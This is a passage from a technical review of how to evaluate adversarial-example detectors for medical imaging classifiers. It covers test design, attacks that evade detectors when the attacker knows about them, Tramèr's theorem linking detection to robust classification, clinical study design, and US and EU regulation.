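It is unclear from the paper whether the 95% refers to clean or attacked images, but either result would be a serious problem for a hospital. If it refers to clean images, the Mahalanobis detector missed about 24% of DeepFool attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it refers to attacked images, the detector wrongly flagged about 24% of clean images when set to catch 95% of the attacks.

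Other parts of the paper's results are unreliable. Its AUROCs are identical to two decimal places for the two networks, for all four attacks and both scores, which is almost certainly a copying error. The accuracies are also inconsistent. If 95% of one group and 76% of the other are classified correctly, overall accuracy must be between 76% and 95%, whatever the size of each group, but the paper reports 61.95% for DeepFool on the VGG-19. The exact percentages in the table therefore deserve some caution. The finding that DeepFool is harder to detect than FGSM is more reliable, because it holds for both scores and both networks, and Lee and colleagues found the same on images of house numbers when they fitted their detector to FGSM.

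### Which attacked images count

Even with the attack fixed, the result depends on which attacked images are counted. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report an average detection rate of 94.8% for their random-noise detector, at a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. That detection rate includes only successful attacks on images that the classifier had originally diagnosed correctly.

Discarding failed attacks noticeably changed the test set. PGD and BIM changed 93% to 100% of diagnoses, but FGSM changed only 71%, and DeepFool 62.6% on one of the networks. The average also uses the noise level that worked best for each network, so it is somewhat optimistic.

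For one ResNet on chest X-rays, they kept the failed attacks in and varied which images they counted.

| Images counted | Number | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis had a probability above 80% | 429 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| Above 70% | 481 | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Above 60% | 529 | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Above 50% | 557 | 93.8% | 3.0% |
| All images | 624 | 86.1% | 3.0% |

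The fall from 98.0% to 86.1% comes from adding images that the classifier was unsure about or got wrong. Failed attacks don't explain it, since every row includes them. The last row adds 67 images that the classifier had already misdiagnosed, and the detector flagged only about 15 of them. These misses matter little because an attacker doesn't need to alter such images.

Leaving out the uncertain images is harder to justify. The table's fourth row has 128 more correctly diagnosed images than the first, and the detector flagged about 80% of the added images. A fraudster could alter only borderline cases, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, so a test restricted to confident diagnoses may leave out the images most likely to be altered.

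The most useful figure for judging harm is the detection rate among successful attacks on all correctly diagnosed images, including borderline ones, because missing an attack that failed to change the diagnosis does not harm the patient. On the same network and X-rays, this rate was 98.8% to 99.3%, depending on the attack.

### A test grid

A better test runs several attacks at several sizes and records both whether each attack works and whether the detector catches it. The number to plot is the harmful-miss rate:

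harmful-miss rate = s × (1 − d)

where s is the share of correctly diagnosed images whose diagnosis the attack changes, and d is the detection rate among those successful attacks. This invented example shows why neither number is enough alone.

| ε in grey levels | Attack success | Detection rate | Harmful-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| 1 | 98% | 60% | 39% |
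| 2 | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Attacks are most likely to fool the classifier without being detected when their strength, ε, is half a grey level. The smallest attacks are the hardest to detect but rarely fool the classifier. The largest always fool the classifier, but the detector catches them all. A paper that tested only attacks of four grey levels would report a perfect detector. Since the attacker chooses ε, the result to report is the highest rate of successful, undetected attacks at any ε, not the average.

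Li, Pan and Zhu used a related measure. They add up the misdiagnosed clean images that pass the detector, the clean images it rejects, and the attacked images that pass and are misdiagnosed, then divide by the number of clean images. With a classifier trained to resist attacks, the detector reduced this score much more when the attack was twice as large. PGD at 1.3 grey levels did little harm, and the detector lowered the score only from 0.223 to 0.215. At 2.6 grey levels, the classifier diagnosed only 17.5% of the attacked scans correctly, and the detector lowered the score from 0.912 to 0.450.

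Their measure counts a rejected clean image as being as bad as a missed attack, and it assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked images. A hospital where attacks are rare should keep the two kinds of error separate. It can fix the threshold on clean images first and then fill in a grid like this one:

| Attack | ε in grey levels | Steps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | After one step |
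| PGD, early stop | Same | Up to 10, 40 and 100 | At the first wrong diagnosis |
| PGD, full run | Same | 10, 40 and 100 | After the last step |
| Carlini–Wagner | Same | 100 | When the wrong logit leads by κ = 0, 2 or 5 |
| DeepFool | No limit, so record the size reached | Up to 50 | At the first wrong diagnosis |
| PGD on a substitute model | Same as FGSM | 40 | After the last step |
| Shuffled PGD changes | Same as FGSM | None | Not an attack |

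Each row should give the attack success rate, the detection rate among successful attacks and the harmful-miss rate. If the attack succeeds noticeably more often with 100 steps than with 40, it had not finished at 40, and the tester should add steps until the success rate levels off. The shuffled changes are a control. If the detector flags them as often as the real attacks, it is detecting noise of that size and would probably also flag a grainy scan.

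Each classifier and type of image needs its own run of the grid. Le Traon and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg found that conclusions about the robustness of chest X-ray classifiers varied greatly with the dataset, the network and the measure of robustness. Running the grid takes mostly computing time. Running 100 steps of PGD at six sizes on 1,000 images requires 600,000 gradient calculations.

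### What an FGSM-only test can establish

FGSM takes little compute. The gradient's sign is the same at every perturbation size, so attacking 1,000 images at six sizes needs only 1,000 gradient calculations. This makes FGSM a good first check that the detector and its software work at all.

A poor result against FGSM is more informative than a good one. LID's weak scores against FGSM on skin images and chest X-rays were enough to count against it without testing other attacks. The Mahalanobis detector in the malaria study separated FGSM images almost perfectly but had trouble with DeepFool, and in Li and Zhu's black-box tests FGSM was the easiest attack to detect. FGSM also changes the diagnosis less often than iterative attacks do.

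A detector that passes a test using only FGSM can catch one-step changes to an image, of the sizes tested and made with the gradients of the network tested. It may still miss an iterative attack of the same size, or one that stops as soon as the classifier's diagnosis changes.

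## Testing against an attacker who knows about the detector

The attacks in that grid don't take the detector into account, but an attacker who knows about it can try to keep the feature vectors from looking unusual. In tests against such attackers, medical detectors that had been nearly perfect against ordinary attacks mostly failed.

### Why a fixed test does not measure security

A detection rate measured on fixed attacks covers only the images tested, but security depends on every image the attacker could have made. A scan is safe from changes of size up to ε only if, for every altered version within that limit, the detector flags the image or the classifier still diagnoses it correctly. An attacker who finds one version that fails both conditions can cause a misdiagnosis without being detected.

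No test can check every altered version of an image. With an ε of one grey level, each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. That gives 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions, a number with about 72,000 digits. The test grid checks fewer than 100 altered versions of each image. A fixed test can therefore show that a detector is insecure, but passing it doesn't show that the detector is secure.

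### What the attacker might know

An attacker's knowledge of the detector comes in roughly three levels:

- Nothing. The attacker may suspect that there is a detector but does not know what it measures.
- Its type. The attacker has read, for example, that the product uses a Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, but lacks the mean, the covariance and the threshold.
- Its parameters. The attacker has the detector itself and can compute the score of any image.

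An attacker's knowledge of the classifier is separate from their knowledge of the detector. They might have the classifier but know nothing about the detector, or know what type each one is without having either.

Papers often call any attack that takes the detector into account "adaptive", so it helps to check how much the attacker knows about the detector. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*, which is not about medical images, tests two levels of attacker knowledge separately. In one test, the attacker knows the detector's full internal workings. In the other, the attacker has only a stand-in detector, trained from a different random start on a limited part of the data.

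### Results on medical detectors

Levy and colleagues rebuilt Li and Zhu's single-Gaussian chest X-ray detector and found that its AUROC fell from 96.9% against the original attacks to 0% against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, with the same limit on the perturbation. Every attacked image therefore scored as less suspicious than every clean one, so any alarm threshold that caught an attacked image would also flag every clean image. A hospital could also flag unusually low scores, but an attacker who knew about that rule would need only an average score.

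Li, Pan and Zhu's mixture-of-Gaussians detector, which they paired with a classifier trained to resist attacks, did somewhat better. Its combined accuracy fell from 52.1% to 14.1% on retinal OCT scans and from 45.4% to 19.4% on chest X-rays. Levy and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to gradients that were harder to compute. Such gradients make one way of searching for images that evade the detector less effective, but there may be just as many of these images.

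Yao and colleagues tested detectors with AUROCs near 100% against attacks designed to evade detection. Most of the AUROCs fell below 80%, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to between 0% and 33%. The table shows their results for PGD at one grey level, with and without this evasion, and gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Detector | Retina, AUROC | Retina, detection rate | Chest X-ray, AUROC | Chest X-ray, detection rate |
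|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% → 73.4% | 98.6% → 13.2% | 100% → 82.3% | 100% → 50.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% → 4.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| LID | 99.6% → 73.2% | 98.6% → 35.5% | 100% → 49.1% | 100% → 1.5% |
| SVM on feature vectors | 99.8% → 23.1% | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 5.8% | 100% → 0% |
| Neural network on feature vectors | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 8.2% | 100% → 33.7% | 100% → 0% |

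The best result in the table is for kernel density on chest X-rays, which caught half of the attacks but also flagged a tenth of all clean images. The hidden attacks still changed the diagnosis of 99.5% of the retinal images and 90.9% of the X-rays.

The attackers in this experiment had access to the classifier but did not know the detector's type or parameters. Keeping the detector secret therefore gave the hospital little protection. An attacker who also knew the detector could presumably do at least as well.

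Yao and colleagues also found that a larger ε made ordinary attacks easier to detect but made attacks that hide their changes harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 photographs, doubling ε from about 8 to 16 grey levels raised kernel density's AUROC against ordinary BIM from 76.4% to 87.5%. Against hidden attacks, it lowered the AUROC from 30.1% to 24.0%, because the attacker had more room to adjust the features. So even if the harmful-miss rate falls to zero at large ε in the test grid, it may not do so for an attacker who knows about the detector.

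Attacks seem easier to hide from the detector in medical images than in photographs. Hiding the attack lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 100% to 0% on chest X-rays with a perturbation of one grey level, but only from 91.4% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10 with eight. This fits the stress test, in which medical features were easier to move.

### Has any recent medical detector held up?

No medical image detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to have passed a published test against attackers who know about the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska come closest to claiming this when they list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the strengths of their noise-based detector in their conclusion. But they report results only for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, and none of these attacks takes the added noise into account.

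They argue that noise destroys information, so an attack that survives it is hard to make. This is plausible for the attacks they ran, which stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, but their experiments don't test whether it is true of other attacks.

Detectors also did poorly in recent tests on everyday photographs. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly, its AUROC fell to between 0.6% and 16.2%. Even their verifier missed about half of such attacks.

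### A theorem that needs no attack

A detector can also pass a test against an informed attacker because the testers failed to find an attack that exists. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) describes a check that avoids this problem because it requires no attack.

The theorem treats the classifier and the detector as one system, which either returns a diagnosis or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if:

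- it accepts x and diagnoses it correctly, and
- for every image within ε of x, it either rejects the image or returns the correct diagnosis.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust to changes of up to ε on all but a fraction β of clean images. Tramèr proves that one can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust to changes of up to ε/2 on all but at most a fraction β of clean images. On unmodified images, the new classifier makes no more errors than the original system, counting each false alarm as an error.

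The new classifier works as follows when it receives an image x̂, which may be clean or altered:

1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts it, return that diagnosis.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the diagnosis of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random diagnosis.

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

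If the system accepts x̂, the diagnosis is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x and the system never returns a wrong diagnosis there.

If the system rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first, but that does no harm. The distance from x to x′ cannot exceed the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

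d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the system accepts x′, the system's diagnosis of x′ must be correct. The classifier never reaches step 3 and always diagnoses x̂ correctly. It can fail only on images where the system is not robust, which make up at most a share β of images.

A single pixel illustrates the proof for ε = 4/255. Suppose the pixel has a value of 100 in the clean image. The attacker may change it by two grey levels, say to 102. The search then covers values from 100 to 104. This range includes the original value, and every value in it is within four grey levels of the original. Because ε limits the change to each pixel separately, the same reasoning applies to all the pixels at once.

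### Where errors on clean images enter

The proof works only if the system accepts the clean image and diagnoses it correctly. If the system rejects the clean image, the search may find nothing, or only an accepted image with the wrong diagnosis. False alarms and ordinary misdiagnoses therefore reduce the number of images the guarantee covers. Without the requirement to accept clean images, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

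Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clean images. The classifier misdiagnoses 30 of them, the detector raises a false alarm on another 50, and for 20 more there is at least one harmful image within four grey levels that the detector misses. The system is robust on the other 900. By the theorem, the new classifier is right about at least 900 images, whatever an attacker does within two grey levels. In general,

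share of robust images ≥ 1 − (misdiagnosis rate + false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate)

The three errors can overlap, so the true share may be higher.

### Why nobody uses this classifier

An exhaustive search would take far too long. Within two grey levels, each of the image's 150,528 numbers can take five values, which gives 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, a number with about 105,000 digits. A gradient method might find an adversarial image that the detector accepts much sooner, but if it failed, such an image could still exist.

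Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, one can build a detector that withstands changes of ε by rejecting any image that has a differently diagnosed image within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image x̂ within ε of the original image x. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same diagnosis as x̂, and that diagnosis must be correct because the classifier withstands changes of ε/2 to x. This detector is just as slow to run, and it also rejects any clean image if the classifier's diagnosis changes within ε/2 of it.

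Together, the two results mean that letting a system reject images at most doubles the perturbation it can withstand, if computing time is unlimited. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this well. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier guaranteed to be right on 39% of images under perturbations of four grey levels with a detector guaranteed on 37% under perturbations of eight.

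### Checking published claims

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers for years, so there are reasonably trustworthy figures for the best ones. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any of these, the results are probably wrong.

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. Four of the 12 appear here, including the original versions of three methods that others later used on medical images. Where ε is a length, it limits the overall size of the change to an image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

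| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | Length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | Length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| NIC, a detector from 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |

None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of those detectors.

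The implied classifier is too slow to build, but Tramèr doubts that extra computation could make it that good. It uses no more training data than the detector did, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but the accuracy does not carry over to new images.

This reply is reasonable but not proven. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that extra computation after an input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and covers specially constructed tasks in which a question can have many valid answers, so it is weak evidence about classifying X-rays. Even so, it means an implausible result from Tramèr's check is a strong reason for suspicion but not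 a refutation.

The check is less decisive for medical detectors. When the October 2026 noise detector was tested on chest X-rays with a ResNet, the classifier misdiagnosed 6% of images, and the detector raised false alarms on 2.9% of clean images and missed 0.7% of successful PGD attacks. The attacks went up to an ε of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If those error rates held against every attack, the system would be robust on at least 90.4% of images, and the theorem would give a classifier at least that accurate against any change of up to 1.3 grey levels.

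That would be a very good medical classifier, but not an obviously impossible one. Without a well-tested record for the same X-rays, the check cannot settle the question, and only a test against an attacker who knows about the detector could.

Many medical results cannot be checked this way because they report only a single AUROC, which usually gives no useful limit on the false-alarm and missed-attack rates at any one threshold.

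### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to systems that withstand every change within ε, but catching the images that one particular attack produces can still be easy. A detector that flags every FGSM image at five grey levels may miss other images within five grey levels, so its success implies nothing about classifiers. Li and Zhu's results against fixed attacks are therefore compatible with the collapse that Levy and colleagues found.

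A robust detector may still be possible, but the theorem shows that building one is about as hard as building a robust classifier, which researchers have only partly achieved.

It also covers only changes whose size obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this excludes the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker may repaint completely. To apply it to a forged tumour in a CT scan, one would first need a suitable measure of how much the forger had changed.

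### Do hospital attackers have the model?

A developer may object that real attackers will not have the classifier, let alone the detector. This objection has some merit. *When Background Matters* (2026), a study of attacks on medical systems that answer questions about images, assumes that attackers can only send queries to the system, as is typical of clinical products, but that they can practise on openly available models.

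Yao and colleagues tested an attacker with less access, who knew the classifier's architecture but not its weights. The attacker trained substitute classifiers on the same data and could change each pixel by up to about four grey levels. The table gives the AUROC against ordinary BIM and against the hidden version, and the share of diagnoses that the hidden version changed.

| Classifier and images | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Diagnoses changed |
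|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retina | 100% → 9.1% | 98.7% → 78.0% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-ray | 95.4% → 85.9% | 92.6% → 89.4% | 76.4% |
| VGG-16, retina | 89.6% → 18.2% | 72.3% → 50.9% | 73.2% |
| VGG-16, chest X-ray | 89.2% → 8.6% | 46.4% → 34.6% | 88.9% |

Keeping the weights secret preserved most of the detection in the second row, but little of the Mahalanobis score's detection in the other rows. In the last row, kernel density was worse than guessing even against ordinary BIM, which changed 98.3% of the diagnoses. An outside attacker would probably be less successful than the attackers in these tests, because hospitals and companies often keep their training images private. But a developer cannot count on that if the product was trained on a public collection.

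Secrecy is also hard to keep once the product is on sale. If every hospital runs the same version, an attacker who extracts one copy of the model can prepare attacks on all of them. Levy and colleagues instead recommend keeping attackers away from the images by securing the hospital network and using digital signatures. A secure network would stop many outsiders, but not a dishonest clinic that takes the images itself.

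The reply therefore does not support a claim of security, but a detector can still be useful, because possible attackers include careless fraudsters using a downloaded FGSM program. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* similarly argues that a detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still have practical value, though the failure limits what its developer can claim.

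### What a developer may claim

| Test the detector has passed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on the real classifier | It catches these attacks, at these sizes and this false-alarm rate |
| Fixed attacks on a substitute classifier | It catches these attacks from an outsider with a similar substitute who ignores the detector |
| Hidden attacks by someone who knows the detector's type but not its parameters | It resists the informed outsiders tested, as long as the parameters stay secret |
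| Direct attacks by someone with the classifier, the detector and the threshold | No attack tried so far evades it more often than the stated rate |
| A mathematical guarantee | No change within ε can cause an undetected error on the stated share of images |

Only the last row rules out attacks that nobody has tried. A claim based on the fourth row may need revising whenever someone finds a better attack, so it should include a date and list the attacks tested.

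A direct test also needs strong attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector's own score, checking that every altered image stays within ε, and reporting how often the attacks change the classifier's answer. In their experiments, the attacks changed it at least 96.4% of the time. If the rate had been 20%, a low number of undetected attacks might have reflected weak attacks rather than a good detector.

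## Clinical validation, regulation and daily use

Researchers tested all the medical detectors described so far on stored images. None of these tests was a prospective clinical study, which would set its rules in advance and then follow new patients from scan to final diagnosis. Such a study may exist, but a hospital should treat a detector's clinical benefit as unproven until the developer can show it one.

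Even a good prospective study could hardly measure the detection rate. If one scan in 100,000 is adversarial, a hospital that processes 1,000 scans a day will receive about four adversarial scans a year, and may not recognise them. Validation therefore needs a study of real patients to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, delays a report or contributes to a missed diagnosis, and a separate test in which the testers create attacks to find out which attacks it catches.

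### Designing the study

The protocol should start with the intended use, because this determines which patients to include and which errors matter. An intended-use statement might be: "In adults having a frontal chest X-ray, the software moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the reading list. If the detector flags the image, the software gives no result and a radiologist reads the scan in the usual order." An insurer that pays claims automatically would need a different study, because no radiologist would see most of the images.

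The FDA (Food and Drug Administration), which regulates medical devices in the United States, described the evidence it wants for AI-enabled devices in draft guidance of January 2025. For imaging software that helps a doctor decide, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. A study of a detector needs a third arm, so that doctors read scans without software, with the classifier, and with both the classifier and the detector. Two arms cannot separate the detector's effect from the classifier's.

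Before the study starts, the developer should lock the classifier, the software that decodes the images, the detector's stored means and covariance, and the threshold. The FDA asks developers to record the version used for each patient and explain any difference between the tested version and the one on sale. These records make it harder for a developer to adjust the threshold after seeing the test results.

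The FDA draft recommends that test data generally come from hospitals other than those used in development, so keeping each patient's images in a single set is not enough. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

The threshold may not suit another hospital's scanners, so the study should report the false-alarm rate at each outside hospital before and after recalibrating the threshold on a separate group of that hospital's patients. The rate before recalibration shows what to expect if a hospital keeps the supplied threshold.

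The clean scans should be consecutive, meaning every eligible scan from a set period, including blurred or badly positioned images, repeat scans and scans of patients with implants. Leaving these out would remove many of the images most likely to cause false alarms. Copying the scans directly from the scanner reduces the risk that someone has already tampered with them.

To measure detection, testers can copy a random sample of the same scans and run the test grid and the informed attacks on the copies. They should do this on an isolated computer, because an adversarial copy that reached the live system could lead a doctor to treat the wrong condition.

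### How many patients

The study needs enough patients to give useful confidence intervals, especially within subgroups. If the detector flags 5 of 100 clean scans from one group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's false-alarm rate is about 2% to 11%. With 50 flags in 1,000 scans, the interval narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%.

The FDA draft lists sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment among the subgroups to analyse. A developer who makes no specific claim about a subgroup should include a reasonable number of patients from it, but not necessarily enough for a statistically conclusive result. A hospital that serves many children, for instance, may want more certainty about the results for children.

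Missed diagnoses take far more patients to measure, because only diseased patients can have one. A detector is not meant to improve the diagnosis of clean scans, so the sensible aim is to show that it does little harm. Suppose that a share p of diseased patients go undiagnosed without the detector, and the hospital wants to rule out an increase larger than δ. For an 80% chance of doing so with 95% confidence, if the detector in fact makes no difference, each group needs about

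n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

diseased patients. With p = 20% and δ = 5 percentage points, n is about 790. If a tenth of patients have the disease, that means 7,900 patients with the detector and 7,900 without it. Ruling out an increase of 2 points would take about 49,000 in each group.

A silent run needs fewer patients. The detector scores every live scan but does not affect care, so researchers can compare the results the classifier reported with those the detector would have withheld in the same patients. This measures false alarms well without delaying care, but it cannot show how radiologists behave when a result is missing or how long flagged scans would wait.

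### Missed diagnoses, delay and workload

The study should also measure outcomes for every patient, including those whose scans the detector flagged, because AUROC does not measure what happens after an alarm.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | Diseased patients whose final report misses the disease, per 1,000 patients |
| Delay | Time from scan to final report, with flagged patients shown separately |
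| Reader workload | Extra minutes of radiologists' and technical staff's time per 1,000 scans |
| Needless follow-up | Healthy patients who have another scan or procedure because of an alarm |

Average waits across all patients can hide the delay for flagged patients. Suppose 950 patients get a result in 5 minutes and 50 flagged patients wait 4 hours. The median wait is 5 minutes and the mean is about 17. The 95th percentile is also 5 minutes, because exactly 95% of patients have the short wait.

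How much work flagged scans add depends on whether a radiologist would have read them anyway. At three minutes each, 50 flagged scans a day take two and a half hours. All of that time is extra if the software normally clears healthy scans without a radiologist. If a radiologist already reads every scan, most of it would have been spent anyway, and the only added work is checking the file and recording the result.

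### How rejecting hard cases flatters the classifier

A detector can make a classifier look more accurate without improving any diagnosis, by holding back clean scans that the classifier tends to get wrong. Li and Zhu suggested that their detector did this on chest X-rays, but the improvement they measured was too small to confirm it.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have clean scans, and 100 of these patients have the disease. The detector flags 50 scans, exactly its 5% target.

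| | All patients | Held back | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, found by the classifier | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Diseased, missed by the classifier | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Healthy, cleared by the classifier | 810 | 10 | 800 |
| Healthy, wrongly called diseased | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The classifier finds 80% of the disease across all patients. On the scans that pass, it finds 94% (75 of 80), and its overall accuracy rises from 89.0% to 92.1%. The higher figures could truthfully appear in a brochure, but the classifier has not changed, and the number of diseased patients it correctly identifies without help has fallen from 80 to 75.

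The detector also holds back 20% of diseased patients' scans but only 3.3% of healthy patients' scans, so an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can mean that one in five diseased patients has to wait.

The benefit to patients depends on whether a radiologist reads the 50 scans promptly. If one does, and finds the disease in 18 of the 20 diseased patients among them, the hospital finds 93 cases in all and misses 7. If no one reads them, it finds 75 and misses 25, which is worse than having no detector.

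Some of the gain in the good outcome comes from adding a radiologist. To separate this effect from the detector's, the study can send 50 randomly chosen scans to the same radiologist. On average, five would be from diseased patients. The classifier alone would have found four of these, and the radiologist, at the same 90% success rate, would find 4.5. The total number found would rise only from 80 to 80.5, so in this example the detector flags scans that are useful to review. A stricter comparison would send the radiologist the 50 scans on which the classifier is least confident, which requires no detector.

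Li, Pan and Zhu counted every rejected clean scan as an error, which can understate how well a detector works when radiologists review the rejected scans. Measured this way, their detector lowers accuracy from 89.0% to 87.5%, even if the radiologist diagnoses every rejected scan correctly. A study should report the classifier's results on all patients, its results on the scans that passed, the share of scans rejected, and the final diagnoses after review.

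### What US law requires

The main binding rule on medical device cybersecurity in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a network connection or even a USB port as the ability to connect to the internet. Almost any classifier that receives scans over a hospital network would therefore qualify as a cyber device.

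A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after the product goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates and patches;
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The FDA guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. It recommends that devices detect and log suspected attacks, and alert users to abnormal behaviour. Its examples of security events are configuration changes, network anomalies, login attempts and unusual traffic, and do not include images with unusual feature vectors.

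The FDA draft of January 2025 describes a risk to AI-enabled devices called "model evasion", in which an attacker modifies an input to make a model misclassify it. It recommends that developers consider adversarial training and strict checks that input data conform to expected patterns. A detector that reads internal layers could be one such check, but the draft does not recommend one. It mentions anomaly detection as a defence against data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data.

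The draft also sets a minimum of two security tests. Malformed input testing feeds the software broken or unexpected files, and in penetration testing, testers try to break into the system. Neither can replace the test grid, because an adversarial image is a well-formed file and a penetration tester can break into a network without attacking the classifier.

The FDA has not yet finalized this draft. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but even the final version would contain recommendations, not requirements.

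The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission if the device needs changes later. A manufacturer can describe planned changes and the tests for them in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on what to include in a plan.

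Such a plan could cover refitting the detector whenever the classifier changes. A hospital should be careful about refitting the detector itself, because a detector with new parameters may no longer be the product the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer could instead offer several tested thresholds for hospitals to choose from. The 2025 draft allows for devices with multiple predefined operating points if the manufacturer describes how they work.

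### What European law requires

As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The article explicitly includes adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, among these attacks.

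This is the nearest any of these texts comes to requiring a detector, but "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and the article does not specify a method. A manufacturer might argue that adversarial training, signed files and a secure network are enough. A manufacturer that relies on a detector would need to explain why the detector works against the attackers it expects, which is difficult given the results against informed attackers.

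A diagnostic classifier normally counts as high-risk under the Act, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. Summaries of the amendment also give 2 December 2027, which is the date for other uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

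The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage the information-security risks of their software. MDCG 2025-6, a set of answers that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board published in June 2025, explains that the regulation and the AI Act apply side by side. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both.

The relationship between the two laws may change again. A European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). A manufacturer planning for 2028 should therefore recheck both laws before settling its documentation.

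### International principles and the overall position

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Both sets are nonbinding and call for sound security practice, test data independent of the training data, and monitoring after release. The FDA draft cites one of the principles, which concerns how well the doctor and the software perform together.

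AAMI, a standards body for medical devices, offers more detailed technical advice. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI's document CR515:2025, which covers threat modelling for machine-learning devices. Threat modelling is the systematic listing of possible attackers and routes of attack.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it says about attacks on images |
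|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, US | Binding for cyber devices | Requires general security processes, with no named method |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, recommendations only | Recommends detecting, logging and reporting security events |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft, recommendations only | Names model evasion and suggests input checks |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, recommendations only | Could cover refitting a detector |
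| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Requires management of information-security risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |
| Good machine learning practice principles | Recommendations only | Call for good security practice in general |

None of these texts requires a detector that reads a classifier's internal layers. A product can meet every current rule without one, so hospitals and manufacturers can choose whether to add it.

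### Where the detector runs

The detector should score exactly the numbers that the classifier receives. A typical sequence is:

1. The software checks the digital signature on the scan file, if there is one.
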